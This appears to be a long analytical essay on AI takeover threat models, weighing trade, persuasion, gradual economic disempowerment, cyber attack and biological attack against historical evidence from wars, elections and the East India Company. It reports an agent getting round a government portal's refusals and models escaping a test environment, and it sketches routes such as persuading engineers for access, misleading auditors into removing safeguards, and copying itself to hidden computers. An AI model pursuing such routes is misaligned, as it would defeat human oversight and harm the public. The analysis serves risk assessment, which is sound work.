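One critic asked why Barnett's comparisons left out the distribution of power among species, where humans are far ahead of every other large animal. Many AI systems together could also leave humans with very little power, even if no single system had much. In Barnett's peaceful alternative, humans might become relatively powerless but keep their property and legal rights. That would still be a takeover if people had not wanted it and could not reverse it.

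People also might not be able to keep their property. Critics pointed out that those who control armed force have often seized the wealth of those who do not. AI systems would have reason to fear this too. If they owned 95 per cent of all capital but could not vote, human governments might tax most of it away. AI systems that expected this might want weapons to protect themselves, and people would then have more reason to fear them.

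Another objection is that an AI system might have so much to gain that the waste of war would give it little reason to seek a deal. Suppose it hopes to use most of the sun's energy. A war that destroyed much of the world economy and delayed the system by 50 years might then seem like a small loss. A deal would still be possible, because people might gladly give up the rest of the solar system to keep the Earth.

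The most difficult objection for Barnett is that an AI system might not have time to grow rich. With help from powerful AI, people might soon learn to build systems that reliably share their aims. A system with other aims would then have to use any advantage quickly or lose it. Barnett answered that this objection depends on all such systems being allied against humans, which he does not expect. But he agreed that it would be hard to transfer a great deal of power peacefully within a few years.

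Because developers keep replacing their models, AI as a whole can grow stronger while each system's own opportunity shrinks. Suppose a system has a 5 per cent chance of taking over now, and its successor will have a 50 per cent chance in two years. If the successor will have different aims, the current system gains nothing by waiting, so it may attack at odds that a rising state would not accept. Such attempts would usually fail and would warn people of the danger. If the system expects its successor to share its aims, it has good reason to stay quiet and let the successor try.

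## Could AI systems gain control through persuasion or economic dependence?

An AI system waiting for a better moment to attack might never need to, because people may give it enough power in the meantime. It could persuade them to do so, or become too useful for them to overrule. AI systems are already very good at changing opinions, but there is little evidence that this could give them control. Economic dependence is harder to test but could last longer, and one trading company did come to rule most of India. Wars between states are little help in judging either route, because lists of wars leave out takeovers in which the losing side cooperated.

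### From one opinion to an institution

*Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, describes a simple way to turn persuasion into power: convince your fellow citizens that something is a good idea, then pass a law. Several things have to go right along the way:

1. People encounter the message and pay attention to it.
2. They change their minds.
3. The change lasts until they have a chance to do something about it.
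4. They act on it, for example by voting, giving money or carrying out an order.
5. Enough of them act, or the right few do, for an institution to change course.
6. The new course survives later attempts to reverse it.

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, and a few measure the third and fourth. A takeover would require all six.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, published in *Science* as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom each talk with one of 19 language models for an average of about nine minutes. The researchers instructed each model to persuade the person to adopt a particular political position. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

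Conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. A month after people talked with one of the models, GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Prompting a model to use facts and evidence worked better than prompting it to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, which is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting their individual weaknesses.

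More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. Accuracy may have fallen because a model that has to produce many claims runs short of true ones.

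These experiments did not show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the topics, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. AI systems still moved people's agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with humans, depending on the group.

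The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write at human speed and length, they did no better than debaters who had practised against them. This advantage may be limited, since people can read only so fast, so it is weak evidence that a much more intelligent system could talk anyone into anything.

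Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Someone who started at 40 on the scale would on average have moved to about 53, then back to about 42. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which talking with an AI system made them 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI systems changed attitudes mostly among people who disagreed with the petition, and got signatures mostly from people who already agreed with it. These results conflict with *Artificial Influence*, which suggests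 that changing attitudes is often the most dangerous kind of persuasion because attitudes closely reflect what people do.

An AI system seeking power might therefore do better to mobilise people who already want AI to have more authority than to persuade those who don't. But signing a petition takes almost no effort or risk, so these results may not apply to an official deciding whether to break the law.

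### Reaching people outside an experiment

Researchers pay people to take part in persuasion experiments, but political campaigns have to compete for voters' attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of getting that attention in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They found that the chatbots of the time were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements, and that telling people they were talking to an AI did not make a chatbot less persuasive. They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning. But ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because few voters will have a long political conversation with a chatbot.

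The average effect across a country is much smaller if AI systems reach only some of its voters. If they had one conversation with a tenth of the voters, and it worked as well as in the 2026 experiments, average agreement across the country would rise by about 1.3 points at first, but only 0.2 points of that rise would remain some months later. An assistant that people consult every day could have a larger effect, though Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the change.

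Governments have long tried to influence foreign voters. Between 1946 and 2000, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) intervened 117 times in other countries' elections, in about one in nine competitive national elections. In *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, Dov Levin compared 698 elections and estimated that an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about 3 percentage points.

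Open help, such as a public promise of aid, added about 5.4 points. Secret help added about 2.3, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. An AI system that was hiding its aims would usually be limited to secret help.

Even the 3-point average probably overstates what a typical attempt would achieve. Levin argues that great powers intervene only when the race is close and a local party is willing to work with them, so they avoid hopeless cases. Intervention can also hurt the side it supports. *Dragging Them over the Finish Line*, a chapter from Levin's later book, estimates the effect in a country's founding elections at minus 6.7 points.

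Recent influence operations have used AI, with mixed results. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian operation. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the Russian operation ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for.

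In another scheme, the Russian operators posed as an education authority in Peru and got schools to hold activities about Ukraine. Mediafax's *Dezinformare cu ajutorul ChatGPT* reports that one event featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Polish civilians. The Polish press covered the event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed barring Bandera's supporters from Poland.

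OpenAI rated the Russian operation 5 on a six-level scale of impact. In 2024, it had rated none of five operations above 2, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel attempting to use AI for propaganda*.

AI explains only part of the increase. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, as Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* notes, and they relied on real employees and real journalists to spread their message. The Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under invented names in about a dozen outlets. They also used AI to produce batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little sign that people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. OpenAI can describe only the operations it catches, and it may miss the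 most skilful ones.

### Why changing opinions is not control

A state can help a candidate win an election and still not control them afterwards. In Yugoslavia in 2000, the United States backed Vojislav Kostunica against President Slobodan Milosevic, partly by promising to lift sanctions if Milosevic lost. Levin estimates in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter* that Kostunica would not have won outright in the first round without this help. Even then, Milosevic gave up power only after huge demonstrations. The United States wanted Milosevic sent to the international war crimes tribunal, but Kostunica later opposed this.

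An AI system that helped a politician into office could have the same trouble. It would have less trouble if the politician then dismantled the checks on their own power, because it would have fewer people to influence. Levin told E-IR, a website on international relations, that successful secret interventions make democratic breakdown more likely, partly because they tend to bring authoritarian-minded candidates to power.

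An AI system might not need public support if it could persuade a few people in the right positions. Its chances would depend heavily on whether it needed only one of them to agree or all of them. Suppose it needs one engineer out of 100 to give it access to a computer network, and each has a 2 per cent chance of agreeing. If it can ask them all, it has an 87 per cent chance of success. If it needs five officers to obey an illegal order, and each has a 50 per cent chance of obeying, it has only a 3 per cent chance.

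The engineers could also report the AI system. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and the system approaches them one at a time until someone either agrees or reports it. Its chance of success falls from 87 per cent to about 29 per cent. Companies can lower that chance further by requiring two people to approve anything important and by making it easy to report strange requests. Hackenburg and colleagues point to auditors of AI systems as a particularly worrying target, since an auditor wrongly convinced that a system was safe might remove the other safeguards.

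### Gradual disempowerment

AI systems could also gain power without persuading anyone to give it to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need police and soldiers who will follow orders. Voting and consumer choice also lead institutions to serve people, but the paper argues that being needed may matter more, and that people overlook this because they have always been needed.

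AI could remove that need in several stages:

- Companies that use AI for work and for decisions can undercut those that rely on people, so even reluctant companies follow.
- People earn a smaller share of income and have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce what they want.
- Governments collect more tax from AI profits and less from workers. Some oil-rich states already pay less attention to their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.
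- Automated police and armies carry out orders that people might have refused, so protests and strikes lose much of their force.

Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A long general strike that halved those taxes would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If those taxes had fallen to 10 per cent of revenue, the same strike would cost it 5 per cent, and the government could wait for the strikers to give up.

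This could happen without any AI system planning it, because each company or government may just be trying to keep up with its rivals. The result would be an AI takeover only if AI systems, rather than a few rich owners, ended up in charge.

This process has not yet gone far. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American output at around 60 per cent, where it has stayed for over a century, and consumer spending's share at about 70 per cent. Hundreds of millions of people now talk with chatbots every week, but widespread use does not necessarily mean dependence. A hospital that uses AI to draft letters could go back to typing them, but it would find it much harder to stop using AI if it had dismissed the staff who knew how to run the hospital.

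The labour share may also give little warning. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of the tasks. They recommend also tracking measures such as AI's share of output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that people would fight back. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios include the pressures that push AI forward but leave out those that would hold it back, such as political movements and social conflict. People might even react before the danger arrives, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

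Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult, because companies and countries that hold back will lose to those that do not. This argument is more convincing for the later stages than for the early ones, when governments still need workers and voters and a popular movement can get laws passed. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think a quiet loss of control is less likely, but not a reason to think the future is safe, because resistance could also turn violent.

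Another objection is that people could have power without jobs by owning shares in AI companies and living on the income, as many retired people do, with AI advisers to manage their money. But shares are worth something only as long as a government enforces their owners' rights, and people who lived entirely on investments would have no wage to fall back on if they lost them. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI would have a similar weakness, because people would then depend on the government more than it depended on them.

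Some critics also doubt that people could lose control of AI systems that did what their owners wanted, because the owners would see what was happening and change the instructions. Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems would serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge of those institutions. Britain's tax authority, for example, still collects money in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it.

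However, British monarchs did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's supporters fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion that leading nobles had invited. If that history is a guide, the people in charge may notice that they are losing control and use force to keep it.

Barnett, who expects AI systems to prefer trade to war, questions whether a gradual loss of power would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Barnett points out that aristocrats lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that few people regret it. This argument is about whether to welcome the change and does little to show that the change is unlikely. Aristocrats also kept the same legal protections as everyone else, and other humans still ran their society.

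### The East India Company

English merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade in Asia, and for most of its first 150 years the company needed the permission of Indian rulers to do so. In the 1680s it fought the Mughal Empire for better trading terms. It lost, paid an indemnity and asked for a pardon.

Trade worked better. The company brought in silver and bought cloth, and many of Bengal's weavers, merchants and bankers came to depend on its business. In 1717 the Mughal emperor let it trade in Bengal duty-free for a small annual payment. The emperors were also losing control of their provinces, so nobody was in a strong position to revoke the privilege.

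In 1756, the East India Company's trade dispute with the ruler of Bengal, Siraj ud-Daulah, became a war. He objected to the company's fortifications and its abuse of its tax exemption, and captured its base at Calcutta. The company's troops retook the city and defeated him at Plassey in 1757. They had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, most of whom never fought because their commander had made a deal with the company.

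The company made that commander, Mir Jafar, the new ruler, but he could not pay what he had promised it. His successor, Mir Qasim, tried to end Bengal's dependence. He built up his own army, then abolished internal customs duties for everyone, which removed the company's advantage over local merchants. The company went to war again and beat him and his allies at Buxar in 1764, this time in a hard-fought battle. The next year the emperor granted the company the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

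Those taxes paid for more soldiers, most of them Indian, and by the early nineteenth century the company had an army of about 200,000. Other Indian rulers paid the company to station troops in their territory and gave up control of their own defence. When the state of Awadh fell behind on its payments, the company took about half of Awadh's land.

The East India Company gained money, allies and local knowledge through trade, but it needed an army to become a ruler. Both of its wars in Bengal began when a ruler tried to limit its privileges. AI systems might face a similar conflict if a government tried to stop using them. People could still take back control unless the systems could prevent it, either by force or by making the consequences unbearable.

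The East India Company started with ships, cannon and the support of a powerful state, which AI systems might lack. But it could not rule without Indian soldiers and taxpayers, a weakness that AI systems might not share. In 1857 much of its Bengal army mutinied. British troops helped put down the rebellion, but the British government abolished the company's rule the following year.

The company's need for Indian labour and taxes did not make it treat people well either. During the Bengal famine of 1769 and 1770, which may have killed millions, it kept collecting most of its taxes. Being needed may protect people less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, at least when their rulers are far away and want quick profits.

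### Which findings about war carry over

Neither route does well on the four checks for applying evidence from wars:

| Check | Persuasion | Economic dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Same mechanism | Mostly no: people comply because they are convinced | Mostly no, until one side uses force |
| Same range of values | No: no past state could talk privately with millions of foreigners at once | No: no past state ran most of its opponent's economy without needing its people |
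| Same selection of cases | No: the lists leave out disputes that never led to fighting | No, for the same reason |
| Same meaning of victory | Rarely: many victors wanted only territory or a favourable peace | Rarely, for the same reason |

The share of wars that weaker states win therefore can't be used to estimate how often AI systems would gain control through persuasion or economic dependence. Estimates of how much good tactics help in battle don't apply either, because skill at placing reserves has little to do with winning an argument or running a supply chain.

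Some mechanisms from wars between states carry over to conflict with AI systems. Lyall found that soldiers from mistreated groups desert or change sides more often. This is relevant to persuasion because an AI system that had won over a president would still need the army to obey. The system might have the most success with officials and soldiers who already resented their government. It would lose this advantage if machines replaced the soldiers.

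Partners in a military coalition often leave the hard fighting to each other, and countries trying to limit their dependence on AI would face a similar temptation. Each would benefit if the others accepted slower growth while it kept relying on AI as before.

The theory of how shifts in power cause wars also applies to economic dependence, since people would have a reason to act before they became too dependent on AI systems to switch them off. But the danger is hardest to see while dependence is still low. By the time it was obvious, switching the systems off might mean going without food deliveries, hospitals and electricity. If people fought at that point, the AI systems might have more resources than they did.

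## Could cyber or biological attack take the place of battle?

Cyber and biological attacks can do great damage without an army, but doing damage is much easier than gaining control. Rival states have attacked each other's computers hundreds of times since 2000 and have hardly ever won a concession that way. AI is making cyber attacks more dangerous, but the evidence on whether it is doing the same for biological attacks is thinner and more mixed. An attacker that wanted to rule afterwards would also need people to obey it, or some way to manage without them.

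### Cyber operations between rival states

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano, Ryan Maness and Benjamin Jensen lead the team behind the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data, a list of cyber operations by one state against a rival. According to the team's account, *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* (Modern War Institute), version 2.0 of the dataset contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020. One entry can cover thousands of intrusions if they belong to the same operation. For each entry, coders record more than twenty facts, including the attacker, target, method, objective and severity, and they note whether the target made a concession.

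The team sorts the incidents into three types:

- Espionage, which steals information, makes up 61 per cent.
- Disruption, which harasses the target briefly, for example by taking a government website offline, makes up 28 per cent.
- Degradation, which damages or destroys part of the target's networks, makes up 10.7 per cent. The best-known example is Stuxnet, which set back Iran's nuclear programme.

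Severity runs from 1, for probing a network, to 10, for an operation that directly causes mass death. No incident scored above 6.

Coders need a news report for each incident and, since version 2.0, also a technical report, so the list cannot include operations that nobody discovered. It also leaves out criminals and other non-state attackers. An AI system acting on its own would not qualify for this list or the Correlates of War list.

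### How often an operation won a concession

About 2.8 per cent of the operations in version 2.0 led to a concession. Earlier versions gave higher rates, with 5.7 per cent of 192 operations in the team's 2018 book and 4 per cent of 272 in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (Valeriano and Jensen 2019). Each percentage works out to 11 or 12 concessions. The rate fell because the researchers added more operations to the list, and almost none of these led to a concession.

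In *Cyber Strategy*, a review of that book, Newsome (2018) objects that the percentage is misleading because most operations never tried to change the target's behaviour. A spy who steals the plans for a fighter aircraft wants the plans and hopes nobody notices. Counting that theft as a failure to win a concession makes hacking look less effective than it is.

The objection makes a large difference to the rate:

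| Operations counted | Number | Success rate if they won all 12 concessions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 433 | 2.8% |
| Disruption and degradation | about 168 | 7% |
| Degradation only | about 46 | 26% |

The last figure is an upper limit, since some of the concessions may have followed other kinds of operation. But the book argues that costly degradation attacks are the kind that tends to work, so the true rate for serious attempts could be well above 2.8 per cent.

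The rate also depends on what counts as a concession. In 2014, hackers working for North Korea broke into Sony Pictures and demanded that it cancel a comedy about a plot to kill the country's leader. Cinema chains dropped the film and Sony cancelled its planned release, but then put it online. The team coded the attack as a failure because North Korea did not get what it wanted. Newsome thinks the attack partly succeeded because other film companies became warier of offending governments.

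Valeriano and Jensen's data on cyber operations don't support the idea that hacking can replace an army. They report that all 11 concessions in the data were temporary at best, and that each attacker had also used other pressure, such as sanctions, negotiations or military threats. So they found no case in which a cyber operation won a concession by itself. However, the data don't include an attacker that had only cyber weapons and a strong incentive to use them fully.

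Hacking makes a poor threat partly because it depends on secrecy. A government can parade its missiles without making them less useful, but a hacker who reveals a way into an enemy's power grid gives the engineers a chance to close it. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that hackers can still coerce a government by harming it and destabilising its leadership until giving in is less painful than holding out. An AI system that knew of a hundred flaws could also use one to prove its ability and keep the rest secret.

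States have also held back. Only about a third of the operations in the 2019 data drew a cyber response within a year, and most of those responses were mild. Valeriano and Jensen argue that governments often hack instead of doing something more dangerous. After Turkey shot down a Russian warplane, for example, a wave of attacks hit Turkish banks and government websites, which was much safer for both countries than an exchange of missiles. So the lack of any incident above 6 on the severity scale partly reflects what governments wanted, as do the death tolls of past wars.

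### The war in Ukraine

Russia had much less reason to hold back after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, so the war there is a better test of what hackers can do when their government wants results.

Russian hackers had been attacking Ukraine for years by then. In December 2015 they cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers, but Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, finds that a decade of such attacks on civilian services achieved no visible military or political aim. The attacks backfired by rallying Ukrainians and their foreign supporters together. Scholars of air power have seen much the same reaction to the bombing of cities.

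Missiles and shells did far more harm than cyberattacks. In a study for Carnegie, Bateman compared their effects on the same types of target, such as electricity, transport and communications. Physical weapons seem to have done at least a hundred times as much damage to almost all of them. This is partly because a technician can often restart a computer within hours, while a power company may wait months for a new transformer.

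CSIS's *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War* found that Russia launched more cyber operations after the invasion, but that they did not become more severe. It predicts that commanders in future wars will keep preferring precision strikes to cyber operations, because they can be more confident of the effect. Some cyber attacks on Ukraine were serious. In December 2023 hackers shut down Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and left about 24 million customers without service, some of them for days. But according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *War in Ukraine’s cyberspace*, 2025 was the first year since the invasion in which no cyber attack had a major effect on Ukrainian society.

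The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* reports that, according to Ukrainian officials in February 2026, Russian hackers were increasingly using their access to the grid to gather information for missile strikes. This makes Russia's army more effective, but it would not help an attacker without missiles.

Ukraine may be an unusually hard target. Its engineers had eight years of practice, and foreign governments and technology companies helped them. Russia also had missiles, so it had less need to prepare a cyber attack that would be enough without them. A surprise cyber attack on a country without that practice or help could do much more harm.

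### What AI changes

Human hackers carried out nearly all the attacks in these records, and AI systems can now do much of the same work. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability and that only trusted testers would have access to its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, "critical" meant that a model could find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

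AI systems have also begun to break into computers without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A month later, technology companies signed an open letter predicting that AI cyber attacks would become more frequent and more complicated within months. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the signatories also expect AI to help defenders fix weaknesses.

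The breach of an Australian government website is the clearest case so far. OpenAI was testing an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines. The agent tried to get data from a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. When the portal refused some of its requests, it found a way around the restrictions. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the dates:

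- On 18 June the agent entered the portal's internal systems, read files that were not public and wrote some of its own.
- On 11 August OpenAI discovered the breach while looking for misbehaviour by its models.
- On 10 September it told the Australian agency responsible, by writing to a public mailbox.

The Medicare breach did little harm. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the portal held only aggregate statistics, with no patient histories or bank details. OpenAI told ITPro that its models had been trying to look up answers and had taken actions the company did not intend (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*).

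The delay in detecting the breach is more worrying than the damage it did. OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done, and the Australian government didn't know until OpenAI told it. An AI system with hostile aims could have used those weeks to prepare. But this agent was only trying to get a few statistics, and it gained no power over Medicare or the country. So although the breach is good evidence that AI systems can get past a government's defences unnoticed, we can infer very little from it about what they could do to a country after that.

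Weaknesses in cryptography could matter more, because so many systems rely on the same few methods. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used one of its models to find better attacks on a new signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and on a deliberately weakened version of the most widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says that neither attack affected any system in use.

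The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December affect cryptography in use, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so organisations can't fix them with a software patch and have to switch to different methods. The two companies plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. The US National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*.

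In this case defenders had the advantage, because the researchers who found the weaknesses told the government and kept their methods secret. They could do so only because they controlled the models and knew what the models had found. If an AI system had found the same weaknesses and told no one, it could have read or forged protected messages until someone else found them.

### Theft, disruption and lasting control

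An intruder that gets into a hospital's computers can gain information by copying the patient records. It can also gain bargaining power by locking the staff out, but only until they restore the system or go back to paper. To control the hospital, it would have to get the staff to follow its instructions every day, even when someone suggests unplugging the computers.

Even an enormous theft may not give the thief control. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which made North Korea richer but gave it no authority over anyone. An AI system could use stolen money to hire people, but its success would then depend more on persuasion or economic influence than on hacking.

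Disruption lasts only while the attacker breaks things faster than people repair them. Suppose an attacker disables 5 per cent of a country's working substations each day, and engineers repair half of the broken ones each day. The share out of action would settle at about 9 per cent. If AI let the attacker disable 50 per cent a day, the share would rise to half. If AI also let the engineers repair 90 per cent of the broken ones each day, it would fall to about 36 per cent. AI could therefore make disruption much worse even if it helped both sides, as with the search for software flaws.

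Hacking might be most useful to an AI system as a way to copy itself to computers that people could not find or switch off. States have no equivalent need, so a list of their cyber operations does not show how well this would work.

### RAND's three extinction scenarios

No comparable list of biological attacks exists, partly because there have been so few. The most thorough public attempt to assess what such an attack could achieve is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

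The RAND report examines three scenarios. The table draws on Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, by the report's lead author, Michael Vermeer, and on The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

| Scenario | What the AI system would need | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | A part in launch decisions, the ability to deceive the people who make them, or unauthorised control of the weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
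| Engineered pandemic | The means to produce and spread pathogens, then to reach survivors in isolated places | Extinction is possible, but its likelihood is unknown |
| Deliberate global warming | Secret production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

People are too numerous and too scattered for nuclear weapons to kill them all. RAND concluded that even if an AI system could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions, fallout and cooling would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would also leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. Many of the survivors would be in communities that had cut themselves off, so an attacker would have to find them and kill them in some other way.

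RAND concluded that in all three scenarios an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people until it was too late, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. RAND found that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and would not happen by accident, but could not rule it out. A system capable enough to meet one of the four requirements would be more likely to meet the others, so it would be a mistake to multiply four small probabilities together as if they were independent.

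The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had tried to predict the plans of something far more intelligent than its researchers, and had given no reason why such a system would use only these three methods. One commenter answered that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name one that RAND missed.

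Each has a point about a different part of the report. The finding on nuclear weapons depends mostly on the number of warheads and the amount of farmland, which intelligence does not change. The judgment that it would be very hard to deceive people for long enough depends on how clever the deceiver is, so it could become outdated as AI systems improve.

### Whether AI helps people with biological work

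RAND found that an AI system would need either people or generally capable robots to carry out the physical work of a biological attack. Until such robots are common, the system would depend on human accomplices, who might not know what they were helping with. It would have many more potential accomplices if AI could make up for people's lack of training.

Early studies found that chatbots gave people little help in planning biological attacks. In a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about biological threats, and half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, differences small enough to be due to chance. In a RAND study that month, teams with a chatbot produced attack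 plans no more workable than those of teams without one.

Later models did better in written tests. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people using its Claude Opus 4 model scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon. The same year, researchers at SecureBio and other organisations tested expert virologists on practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The experts averaged 22 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent on the full test.

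In laboratory work, by contrast, AI gave novices no clear advantage in a trial published in early 2026. The research group Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of harmless biology tasks in a real laboratory over eight weeks. About 5 per cent of those with AI help (four people) completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those with only the internet (five people). These numbers are too small to exclude a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

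The most likely explanation is that AI can supply knowledge much more easily than practical skill. If so, it may help experts more than novices, because experts already have the skill. History also suggests that attackers need more than knowledge. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and plenty of money. It tried several times in the early 1990s to attack people with biological weapons, but as far as anyone knows, it killed nobody with them. The AI trials all used models from mid-2025 or earlier, though, and today's models are much more capable, so the results probably understate how much AI can now help.

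### Why army size matters less

Numbers matter so much in Lanchester's square law because each extra soldier adds firepower and gives the enemy another target. Cyber and biological attacks do not work this way.

A program costs almost nothing to copy, and one flaw can expose every computer that runs the same software, so a country with ten times as many computers may have ten times as many targets. A contagious disease multiplies inside the population it attacks, as smallpox did in the Americas. The attacker needs no army to spread it, and a large defending army may only give it more people to infect. In the First World War, influenza and pneumonia killed about 45,000 American soldiers, compared with about 53,000 who died in combat. The disease spread more easily in crowded camps and troopships, which a country needs to assemble a large army quickly.

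Other resources still matter, because a rich country has more engineers to repair its networks and more laboratories and factories to develop and produce vaccines. Output per person might therefore be a better predictor than troop numbers of how well a country copes with these attacks, though rich countries also rely more on computers. The standard index of national capability would be especially misleading here, because it counts a large population and a large army as strengths.

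The share of wars that weaker states win is therefore a poor guide to the outcome of a cyber or biological attack. Some lessons from war still apply, because people adapt when attacked, as Ukraine's engineers did.

### Destroying an opponent and ruling one

RAND considered only human extinction, but a takeover might kill very few people, as Germany's conquest of Denmark did. The Existential Risk Observatory gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population. One commenter objected that this changes the subject, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction. The Observatory answered that once an AI system was in control, it could kill everyone later, by any means and at any speed.

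The reply is right that RAND's conclusion offers little reassurance about takeover, but the Dutch example also shows that a conqueror needs much more than destruction. German troops had already overrun much of the country, Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and after the Dutch surrender it governed largely through the Dutch civil service. Months of bombing killed far more people in London, but Britain did not surrender, partly because no German army had landed.

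Disease is even less suited than cyberattacks to ruling people. Covid-19 caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate, and no country took control of another as a result. To coerce people, an attacker has to be able to stop hurting them when they comply. A hacker can switch the power back on, but an epidemic keeps spreading after its victims give in. A biological attacker could bargain only by threatening to release a disease, or by offering a vaccine or treatment that nobody else could make in time.

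An attacker that still needed human workers would also be hurting itself. RAND expects that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down. A cyber attack that cut off a region's electricity could also shut down the data centres there. If an AI system needed parts from 100 specialised suppliers, and each had a 95 per cent chance of staying open through a disaster, the chance of all of them staying open would be less than 1 per cent. A stockpile of parts might keep the system going for a few years, but the system would have to learn to make the parts itself before they ran out.

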